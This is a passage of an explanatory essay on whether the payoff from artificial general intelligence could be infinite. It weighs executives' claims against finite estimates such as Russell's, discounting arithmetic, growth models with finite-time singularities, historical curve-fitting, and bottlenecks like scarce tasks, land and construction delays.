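# Could the payoff from artificial general intelligence be infinite, and could a superintelligence do anything?

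## What is being claimed, and what "unbounded" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one or the other, and computer scientists, economists and investors have made enormously different estimates of what success would be worth. Some people instead say that the payoff would be infinite, or that a superintelligence could do anything. The first claim is about value and the second is about ability, and people often defend the first by appealing to the second.

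### Who has claimed what

The plainest statement about value comes from a comment under an online poll, *What is the market value of AGI?*, on Manifold, a prediction-market website where users bet on future events. "The value of AGI is infinite," the commenter wrote, then added that the value of a market without AGI is also infinite in the long term, only slower to arrive. If the world's value is infinite with or without AGI, the payoff from AGI is one infinite quantity minus another, which has no definite answer, and the comment claims only that AGI would bring that value sooner.

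Executives have made broader claims. In March 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, described to his staff a future of "sustainable abundance" in which every household owns an Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that the robot would produce goods and services "basically with no limit" and that people could "literally just have anything you want". Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), published later that year, gives "Growth is infinite" as its first guiding principle. The explanation beneath it makes the weaker claim that growth in one area need not cause decline in another and that better technology can remedy shortages. The plan also names "the elimination of scarcity" as Tesla's task, though it calls time our "most limited resource".

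Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more careful in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". The qualifiers "good governance" and "theoretically" matter, and both are easy to overlook. heise online's *Altman*, a news report on the essay, changed "wildly abundant" to "unlimited" and then, with some irony, to "infinite". By February 2026, the show notes for an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint with Musk as the guest were advertising the "infinite money glitch" of humanoid robots. The phrase comes from video games, where it means a bug that lets a player create unlimited currency.

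Supporters tend to assume the claim about ability, and critics have stated it more clearly than they have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that humanity will either fail to align AI with its own aims and lose power permanently, or succeed and then use AI to solve every other problem. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objects to people casting AGI as so powerful that its future solutions justify any present harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' harm to the climate by saying that humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change. As the institute reconstructs his reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the data centres should go ahead.

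### What AGI and superintelligence are

People do not agree on what would count as AGI. The term dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, and at first marked a contrast with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules within one narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers "general-purpose AI", which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines as systems that can quickly pick up any kind of task that people do well, alone or in groups, and do it to a high standard. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft uses a commercial definition, under which AGI arrives when AI can create $100 billion in profits. That payoff is finite, and small compared with the estimates below.

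Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about an ill-defined system in an undefined future are nearly impossible to verify now, and that this is partly why they hold attention and investment. The argument is about why people believe the promises and leaves open whether they are true, but it is a good reason to define the terms first.

Both definitions at the head of this section require a system to pass a human standard, by a little for AGI and by a lot for superintelligence. Neither includes the ability to do everything, so that claim needs a separate argument. There is also no single scale on which machines overtake people. Russell points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He concludes that there will be no single moment when AI exceeds human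 intelligence.

### Four meanings of "payoff"

The payoff from an AI system can mean at least four different quantities, and one can be enormous while another is close to zero. Suppose that an AI system designs a cheap cure for a common disease, and that rival firms copy it within a month. Real output, the quantity of goods and services produced after adjusting for price changes, may rise only slightly, since the doses are a small part of what the economy makes. Welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, rises a great deal. The owner's profit is what the firm earned before rivals copied the cure, minus the cost of the research. The expected value, calculated before anyone knew whether the research would succeed, is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

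The distinctions are old. According to Russell, the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed acting to maximise the probability-weighted average of outcomes, and in the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility, a measure of what money is worth to the person who gets it, instead of money itself. Statements about AGI switch between all four. Musk's "no limit" concerned output, or perhaps the welfare of the households that own the robots. His figures for the owner are finite. In January 2025 he predicted that Optimus could bring in over $10 trillion in revenue, before costs, in the long term, according to Fortune (2025). Rogelberg (2025) reported in *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will* that in September he put the robots' eventual share of Tesla's value at 80 percent. The two kinds of statement are compatible, because goods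 can be so plentiful that customers have all they want and the seller earns little on each.

Talk of payoffs also tends to leave out costs. Under a second poll, Manifold's *What is the market value of AGI in your opinion?*, one user defined the value of AGI as the value of the work it can do minus the value of the resources needed to produce and run it. By that definition, the payoff would be negative if the resources were worth more than the work.

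### Infinite, endless and very large

In the strongest sense of "infinite", a quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. Economists call this a finite-time singularity, and some growth models contain one. A simple example is 1 divided by the years left until a deadline, which grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

Growing for ever is a much weaker claim. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year will eventually pass any given size, and in that sense it is unbounded. After a thousand years it would be about 7 trillion times its starting size, but it would still be finite, as it would be at every later date. Growth can also continue for ever and stay bounded. If output starts at $100 trillion and rises by $50 trillion in the next year, $25 trillion in the year after, and so on, with each rise half the size of the one before, it never reaches $200 trillion. So even if there will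 always be more progress, it doesn't follow that the payoff is unbounded, let alone infinite.

An infinity can also come from adding up. Even one dollar a year sums to infinity over endless time if a dollar in the far future counts as much as a dollar today. Economists usually discount instead. They ask what a future stream of income is worth now, its present value, and shrink each year's income by a rate r for every year of waiting. A gain of D dollars a year that lasts for ever then has a present value of

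D / r,

and if the gain itself grows at a steady rate g, the present value is

D / (r − g),

provided that r is larger than g. As g approaches r the present value rises without limit, and once g reaches r the sum is infinite. So a payoff can have an infinite present value although output is finite on every date. Whether it does depends on the discount rate as much as on anything a machine can do.

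Often "unlimited" is simply emphasis. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that general-purpose AI can act as "an unlimited wealth generator". In his next paragraph he warned that AI cannot create more land or raw materials, and that competition for both would grow as societies became richer. Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people*, reported a different kind of claim. In March 2023 Musk said of a world with more humanoid robots than people, "It's not even clear what an economy means at that point". If the usual measures of an economy stop making sense, the payoff becomes hard to state in dollars, but it is not necessarily infinite.

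### The scale of the finite estimates

The best-known large estimate is Russell's. He sets aside indefinite lifespans and faster-than-light travel and asks what it would be worth to raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that a developed country would consider respectable. He takes this, "somewhat arbitrarily", to be the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise by $674 trillion a year, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an immediate, permanent gain of that size is worth $674 trillion / 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion. If the technology takes ten years to phase in, the figure falls to $9.4 quadrillion. If it takes twenty, the figure falls to $6.8 quadrillion, about half the value of the immediate gain.

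That is close to 180 years of the world output he started from. He treats the estimate as a floor because it assumes no further revolutionary inventions, only that machines apply existing knowledge more effectively and at greater scale. The same $13.5 quadrillion appears in lecture slides by Russell. The figure was about $14 quadrillion in the 2023 Senate testimony. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) gave a "minimum cash value" of around $15 quadrillion, "probably far in excess of that".

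"Cash value" is a misleading name for this sum, because it is a gain in the whole world's output, spread over everyone on Earth, rather than an owner's profit. It also does not deduct the cost of the robots and power stations. The sum depends heavily on the discount rate. The same $674 trillion a year is worth $33.7 quadrillion at 2 percent and $6.7 quadrillion at 10 percent. The starting figure is out of date, since world output has passed $100 trillion a year at current prices, though correcting it would hardly change the order of magnitude.

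Russell's number would fall in the second-highest bracket of the first Manifold poll. The brackets are divided at $10 trillion, $100 trillion, $1 quadrillion and 10^18 dollars (a thousand quadrillion), so even the top one starts at a finite amount. When a user asked what 10^18 dollars could even mean, another replied that the world's present wealth is on the order of 10^15 dollars and that humans use about 10^13 watts. If value rose in proportion to energy use, a thousandfold increase in wealth would need about 10^16 watts, which on the commenter's rough figures is all the sunlight falling on Earth.

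A third user of the same poll got a much lower number by counting only what AGI would add to the world as it would otherwise be. That user expected AGI in five to ten years anyway, so the estimate covered only the gain from having it today instead. Assuming growth rose to about 30 percent a year after a gradual takeoff of about five years, that gain was a little over $100 trillion in present value. The user thought this was probably too low, but by less than a factor of ten.

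Professional estimates vary just as widely, and for similar reasons. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has examined one of the most optimistic forecasts, in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. Incomes worldwide would then rise more than 50-fold in 40 years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), whereas real income per person in the United States only doubled over the past 40 years. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared a future of autonomous AI agents with one in which AI only assists people. Giving up the agents until 2045 would cost 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. Much of the gap between this estimate of less than three years of output and Russell's 180 years arises because they answer different questions. Sytsma counts gains only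 until 2045 and compares one kind of AI with another, whereas Russell counts gains forever and compares general-purpose AI with no change.

### The steps to an infinite payoff

None of these estimates is infinite, and no multiplication of them would be. To get from "very large" to "infinite", and to have the infinite sum arrive in somebody's account, a series of further claims has to hold:

1. Output grows without limit. There must be a believable growth process that leads there, and neither scarce inputs nor the laws of physics may bring it to a halt.
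2. Ability grows without limit. This is the usual answer to a scarce input, that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round it, and it requires that more intelligence go on helping with the tasks that matter.
3. Simulation can stand in for the real thing. Where a system cannot obtain the land, the experiment or the experience itself, a good enough computed version has to serve instead.
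4. Value keeps rising with output. The people who receive the extra goods have to go on gaining from them, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that their total stays under some ceiling.
5. The owner can collect. Customers, competitors and governments must leave the owner a lasting share, or, in the boldest version, one company must capture all future value.

The conclusion requires unlimited output, value that keeps pace with that output, and an owner who can collect the value. Unlimited ability and simulation are reasons to think output won't reach a limit, and someone could replace them with other reasons. Russell's figure of $13.5 quadrillion doesn't depend on anything being unbounded, so it could be right even if every item on the list is false.

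Someone who believes the payoff is infinite can also concede that each step is doubtful and argue from expected value instead. A 1 percent chance of Russell's sum has an expected value of $135 trillion, but a chance of an infinite sum, whether 1 percent or one in a billion, has the same expected value as the certainty of one. On this argument the steps need only be possible, and the dispute moves from what AGI could produce to how anyone should make decisions about it.

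## How growth equations reach infinity

Economists describe growth with small systems of equations, and in some of these systems output becomes infinite on a particular date. With one number changed, the same equations give steady growth of a few percent a year. The outcome depends on how strongly output feeds back into the things that produce it.

### Letting machines do the labour

Start with an economy that makes output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L. A standard form, the Cobb-Douglas production function, is

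Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where A is productivity, meaning how much the economy gets out of given inputs, and α is the weight of capital, a number between 0 and 1. People invest a fraction s of output in new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year. Suppose that α is one third and that the number of workers stays the same. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 26 percent, because there are no extra people to run them. Investment also rises by 26 percent, but the amount of capital wearing out doubles. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. Only more workers or higher productivity can restart it.

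Now let capital do the labour as well. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output after AGI as Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is the stock of AI computing power and robots and F is a production function. Because M is added to L, a machine can take any worker's place, and because firms can build more of both K and M, no input is in fixed supply any more. Lumping all the machines together gives the simplest version:

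Y = A·K.

Under full automation, doubling the machines doubles output, so investment keeps pace with wear and the economy grows by s·A − δ every year, where s is the share of output invested, A is the yearly output per dollar of machinery, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. If s is 24 percent, A is 33 cents and δ is 5 percent, growth is about 8 − 5 = 3 percent a year. If the machinery were twice as productive, growth would be about 16 − 5 = 11 percent. Full automation therefore removes the reason for growth to stop, but it doesn't necessarily make growth fast.

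Most estimates of the growth rate are much higher than 3 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat AI systems as workers whose number can be increased through investment. They estimate that hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if people invested about a fifth of it, as Western countries historically have. This assumes software as efficient as the brain.

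In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham starts with 100 million AI systems, each equivalent to a human worker, and doubles their number every year. He calculates that output would rise by a third each year before capital catches up. But the formula yields 59 percent once AI makes up nearly all the labour, given the two-thirds weight he assigns to labour. He argues that output would soon double yearly, until land, energy and minerals held it back. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect a smaller rise, with growth potentially moving towards 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing. At 30 percent, output grows about 14-fold in a decade.

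### When output pays for research

If discoveries raise productivity, A, at a steady rate g instead of leaving it constant as before, output grows at the rate g + s·A − δ, which rises as A rises. With the figures above and g at 2 percent, growth starts at 5 percent a year. Productivity doubles every 35 years, so growth reaches 13 percent after 35 years and 29 percent after 70. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output remains finite at every date.

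Research also costs money, and a larger economy can pay for more of it. Growth theorists often write the production of ideas as

dA/dt = R·A^φ.

The left side is the speed at which productivity rises. R is research effort, and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of productivity, R·A^(φ−1). If R is constant, there are three cases:

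- **φ below 1.** The growth rate falls as A rises. Productivity still passes every finite level eventually, but keeping its growth rate steady takes ever more research.
- **φ equal to 1.** The growth rate is R for ever, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- **φ above 1.** The growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at the date t* = 1 / ((φ − 1)·R·A₀^(φ−1)), where A₀ is productivity at the start.

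As a numerical example of the last case, suppose output starts at 1 and initially grows by 3 percent a year, with the growth rate rising in proportion to output. This is the equation with φ = 2, applied directly to output, and its solution is 1 / (1 − 0.03t).

| Years from the start | Output | Growth rate at that moment | Output if growth had stayed at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
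| 16.7 | 2 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 300% | 2.7 |
| 33.3 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

Output takes 30 years to rise tenfold, three years to rise tenfold again, and less than four months to do so a third time. Each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 33 years and four months.

Weaker feedback only delays infinity if the growth rate still rises with some positive power of output. If the growth rate rose with the tenth root of output, for example, output would reach infinity after 333 years instead of 33. To avoid infinity, the feedback has to be weaker than any positive power. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an example in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of AI's level of development. That level then grows faster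 than exponentially forever but never reaches infinity.

A φ above 1 is a strong assumption, because it means that knowledge makes further discovery easier at an increasing rate. If machines do the research, productivity can diverge under a much weaker assumption, because R grows with the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, replace R with the capital stock K and show that productivity then diverges for any φ above 0. More ideas mean more output, which means more capital, so K behaves at least like an extra power of A.

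If machines also produce all the goods, productivity can reach infinity even though ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 percent. If doubling the machines doubles output, then doubling both the machines and the research multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Output has then grown by more than the inputs, so the next doubling of inputs comes sooner. By their condition, growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines alone multiplies output by more than 1.6.

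Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, shows the same feedback with whole numbers. In his example, output equals the stock of ordinary inputs multiplied by the level of technology. Both start at 1, and each generation increases both by the output it began with. After one generation, both are 2 and output is 4. After the next, both are 6 and output is 36. Applying the same rule once more raises both to 42 and output to 1,764.

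### Two kinds of singularity

People use the word "singularity" for at least two of these outcomes, which Aghion and colleagues separate. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. The economist Robert Solow once joked about the difference, accepting that a quantity might eventually exceed any bound, but not that it would exceed "any stated bound before Christmas". Automating all production of goods leads to Type I if productivity improves steadily, while automating the production of ideas leads to Type II if φ is above 0. On their reading, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast for about 2045 is Type I, while the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge appeared in 1993 to predict Type II.

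In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek describe the range of effects that AI could have in standard growth models. The effects range from slower or even negative growth, through a permanent but finite increase in the growth rate, to the two types of explosion, with Type II at the far end.

Type II can occur without complete automation. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still becomes infinite at a finite date if it responds strongly enough to new ideas. The published proof contained a mistake, but the result holds. In an annotated copy, Charles Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof, and links to another by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The result relies on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which plentiful machines can make up for scarce people.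 If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case, machines must take over every task before growth explodes.

Infinite intelligence is different from infinite output. Kendiukhov models an AI that takes over its own engineering once it matches its human designers. In his illustration, he measures AI by processor speed, which starts at one hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months. The AI reaches the human level after 10 years, and its measured intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. He admits that intelligence is hard to put on such a scale, and processor speed is at best a rough proxy for it. In Aghion and colleagues' model, an intelligence explosion makes output explode only if it also raises productivity at physical tasks, and they doubt that it must.

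### The search for a singularity in the data

The best-known attempt to calculate when growth would reach infinity was about human population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. It argued that people, unlike fruit flies, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running short of food. In the best-fitting curve, population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left until a final date, which is almost exactly the shape of the worked example above. The curve missed the estimates by about 7 percent on average. It reaches infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

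The exact date was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). The paper says that its readers' great-great-grandchildren will not starve, because "They will be squeezed to death." But it also argued seriously for controlling population growth. The curve predicted population well for a generation. In 1994, which Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the halfway point, population was above the predicted level.

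The formula fitted two thousand years of data and then failed within decades. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, it gives about 1.7 trillion people, but the real number is a little over 8 billion. Moving the date five and a half years later, to the edge of the stated margin, still gives more than 30 billion. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

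Roodman repeated the exercise with world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. Starting from 2019, output in his fitted model becomes infinite in 2047 at the median, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Those odds hold only if the equation is right, and Roodman reports evidence against it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than the model predicts from earlier data, and every figure since 1990 has been lower than it predicts. The early figures are also partly guesswork, because nobody measured output at the time.

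Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the past acceleration in growth to a feedback loop. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop ended with the demographic transition, when richer families began having fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that if ideas get harder to find, the same theory requires a growing population just to keep growth steady, so it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers would restore the loop and make growth explosive, since investment can increase their number as food once increased the number of people. This is a better argument than extending a curve because it gives a reason for the acceleration to resume. However, it depends on AI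 being able to replace workers across the economy, which historical data cannot establish.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that economic growth had already begun to accelerate. He notes that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. This would transform the economy only if information could easily replace other inputs and goods, and he points out that consumers cannot eat what their phones produce. To test this, he examined whether spending across 89 categories of American consumption shifted towards the goods whose prices fell fastest from 1929 to 2012. Overall it shifted away from them, as one would expect if cheap goods are a poor substitute for expensive ones.

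On the supply side, Nordhaus looked at production. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six of his tests, including these two. Productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. The share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100 percent, but it is still far below that. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

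These tests are better evidence about the past than about the next few decades. Nordhaus's data end long before AI systems could do much office work. In the worked example, growth rises only from 3 to 6 percent in the first half of the time to infinity, and a few years of noisy statistics could easily hide the early part of that rise. A rise would be harder to miss in a longer record, and Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that growth in the United States has stayed close to 2 percent a year for 150 years. He still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise the rate. The data therefore give no sign of a singularity under way, but they do not show that AI could never start one.

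### An infinite sum of finite payoffs

Present value can also become infinite without an explosion in output. A payoff of D dollars a year that grows at a rate g is worth D / (r − g) today, where r is the discount rate, so its value increases without limit as g rises toward r.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, a payoff of $1 trillion a year is worth $20 trillion if it never grows. If it grows 4 percent a year, it is worth $100 trillion, and at 4.9 percent, $1,000 trillion. At 5 percent, every future year adds the same $1 trillion to the sum, so the sum has no limit.

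The infinite result depends on growth continuing for ever. Suppose that growth matches the discount rate for a thousand years and then stops, leaving the payoff permanently at its new level. The thousand years contribute $1,000 trillion and everything afterwards contributes $20 trillion, so the total present value is $1,020 trillion. However long the rapid growth lasts, the present value is finite if growth later drops below the discount rate and stays there, and nobody can observe whether it will.

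It is also a mistake to raise g and leave r where it was. Somebody who combines today's interest rate of perhaps 5 percent with AI-driven growth of 30 percent gets an infinite value at once, but the two numbers come from different economies. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up. Korinek suggests that a rise in interest rates could be one sign that investors expect AGI. The textbook version, which goes back to work by the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928, is

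r = ρ + θ·g,

where g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is plain impatience and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. Set ρ at 1 percent, and let the payoff grow in step with consumption. If θ is 1, the gap between r and g is 1 percent at every growth rate, so the payoff is worth 100 times its first-year amount whether growth is 2 percent or 30. If θ is 2, the interest rate at 30 percent growth is 61 percent, and the payoff is worth only about three times its first-year amount, compared with 33 times at 2 percent growth.

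Economists usually assume θ is at least 1, in which case no steady growth rate makes the sum infinite. If θ is one half, r rises more slowly than g, and the sum becomes infinite once growth reaches 2 percent. So the formula allows an infinite value, but only under an unusual assumption about how much rich people gain from getting richer.

The profits of an AGI's owner could grow faster than the economy, and so faster than the interest rate, but only for a while. Profits that always outgrew the economy would eventually exceed everything the economy produced.

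### Where the equations stop applying

Most researchers who build growth models that reach infinity do not believe the real quantity would. Kendiukhov writes that AI cannot in practice reach an infinite level of development, and uses the date when the model reaches infinity to mark a change of regime. Growiec and Prettner say that infinite output at a finite date "is not possible physically". Roodman and Kendiukhov both quote the researchers Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who call singularities "always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and compare them to phase transitions, such as water turning to steam. On this view, when a model diverges, something it leaves out has become too important to ignore.

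Delay is one such omission. Equations like dA/dt = R·A^φ treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that each reach the whole world instantly. Real inventions come in larger, separate steps and take time to spread. Roodman points out that this is why his whole-number example never reaches infinity. The numbers after 4, 36 and 1,764 are enormous but still finite.

A growth model's predictions can also be misleading well before the date when predicted output becomes infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance that widespread automation will occur and be followed by explosive growth this century. They define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 30 percent within a year. That rate is finite, but they still warn against confidence in their estimate, partly because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists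 have tested them.

Adding a missing input to a growth model can completely change its outcome. Roodman added natural resources to a version of his model, with sunlight renewing them and production using them up. The plentiful resources brought the explosion forward by a thousand years, but the growing economy then exhausted them and output collapsed.

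## Scarce inputs that keep growth finite

An input holds back growth if people can neither make more of it nor easily replace it, even if it doesn't run out the way natural resources did in Roodman's model. Economists call such an input a bottleneck, and bottlenecks are the main reason many of them doubt that AI will make growth explode.

### How a small input can cap a large economy

Divide an economy's work into the tasks that machines take over and the tasks that they do not. Let X be the amount of work done in the automated tasks and Z the amount done in the rest. The constant-elasticity production function combines them as

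Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

X, Z and output Y all start at 1, and a is the initial share of spending on the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function from the previous section, and enough X can make up for any shortage of Z, which is not possible when σ is below 1.

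Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the automated tasks account for 95 percent of spending. Then ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/Z).

If Z stays at 1 while X grows, output behaves like this:

| Automated work (X) | Output (Y) | Share of spending on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |
| unlimited | 20 | 100% |

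Even when automated work is free and unlimited, output stops growing at 20 times its starting level. By then people spend all their money on tasks that used to make up a twentieth of the economy.

A twentyfold rise would still be an enormous payoff, equal to growth of 16 percent a year for 20 years or 3 percent a year for a century. The cap also rises if Z grows. If people get 2 percent better at the remaining tasks every year, output keeps growing by 2 percent a year after the twentyfold rise. This kind of bottleneck therefore prevents output from becoming infinite on a definite date, but it allows a burst of very fast growth followed by slower growth forever.

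The cap depends heavily on the elasticity σ. With the same 5 percent left over, output can roughly double at an elasticity of 0.2 and rise 160,000-fold at 0.8. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the tasks of a future economy. The closest evidence is on how easily machinery has replaced labour in the United States, where Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Across that range, the cap on output runs from about 12 times to about 500 million times its starting level, so the evidence hardly narrows the estimate.

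The calculation also assumes that displaced workers do nothing useful. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, they move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies Z by 20 as well, so output rises 400-fold instead of 20-fold. Which version applies depends on whether displaced workers can relieve the bottleneck. An accountant might retrain as a nurse if nursing is scarce, but displaced workers can't increase the supply of land.

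### Work that machines have not taken over

Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In his model, people improve slowly and machines improve quickly, and because production depends on all the tasks together, the slow ones limit total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites his example in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all inputs to production, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula above gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, which is pessimistic; at 0.5, output would double.

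Weak links also delay the gains. If the elasticity is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs, output doubles when half of all tasks become free, rises to 50 times its original level when 98 percent do, and reaches 100 times when 99 percent do. The step from 98 to 99 percent adds about as much output as all the earlier steps combined.

Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to the historical record in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which estimates how much of past growth came from automation. Jones says that growth in the United States could eventually rise from its long-run 2 percent a year to more than 5 percent if AI automates nearly all the weak links, which he expects to take decades. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* accepts the exercise as a good measure of past automation but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind, because nothing in the model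 is specific to AI and growth economists would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Someone who expects machines to do every task within a few years disagrees with the pace of automation assumed in the model, and data on past automation can't settle that disagreement.

Other models give far higher numbers for partial automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which describes simulations with the research organisation's GATE model, finds that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Jones's illustration automates half the economy's inputs and produces less total growth than Epoch's model can produce in a year. Both calculations describe an economy nobody has observed, and their results depend heavily on how easy they assume substitution to be.

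People also disagree about how many tasks humans will keep. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI's rapid gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to most other jobs. He argues that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because there is too little demand for it.

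### Land, energy and building time

Some inputs stay scarce even if machines can do every task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use. Land leaves less room for growth. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so an economy that needed land in proportion to its output could grow 67-fold before it covered all the habitable land, including farms and forests. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take 16 years. The shortage would therefore arrive only after a period of explosive growth, and using less land per unit of output would postpone it.

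Construction takes time as well, however much money is available. In the simplest growth model of the previous section, the economy grows by s·A − δ a year, meaning the output it reinvests minus wear. If new machinery takes T years to come into use, the growth rate g becomes the solution of

g = s·A·e^(−g·T) − δ,

because the machines arriving today come from the smaller economy of T years ago. With reinvestment at 16 percent of the capital stock and wear at 5 percent, a three-year delay lowers growth from 11 percent to just under 8. With reinvestment at 60 percent, the same delay lowers growth from 55 percent to 24. Waiting costs a fast economy much more than a slow one.

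Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. They also argue that explosive growth would need only twice the best rate on record, since China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. But China was catching up and could copy factories and power stations that already existed elsewhere, while an economy at the frontier would have to design many of its own first.

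### Services people want from a person

People buy some services partly because a human provides them. An hour of a person's undivided attention takes an hour of their time, and better machines do not change this. Displaced workers could offer more such hours, but the number of people and the length of the day still limit the supply.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this limit is as firm as it looks. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He argues that enough computing power can compensate for whatever a machine lacks, so the demand for a human touch makes automation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. This is convincing when the customer wants a result, such as a cure, but less so when the customer is paying for the person, as at a live concert. Restrepo himself expects that live performance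 and hospitality may remain human work.

Even then, they need not cap growth. Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it. His likely examples include producing food and energy, and keeping order. He calls work supplementary if the economy can outgrow it while its price stays within bounds. Concerts would act like Z in the formula if people would pay any price for them as they grew richer, but the rest of the economy could outgrow concerts if people would switch to other pleasures once tickets became expensive enough. Restrepo classes the arts, hospitality and customer support as supplementary, though he accepts that the classification depends on what people in the future want.

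### An economy that grows as fast as its computers

Restrepo builds these two kinds of work into a model of an economy after AGI. People or computers can do any task:

work done = L + Q/c,

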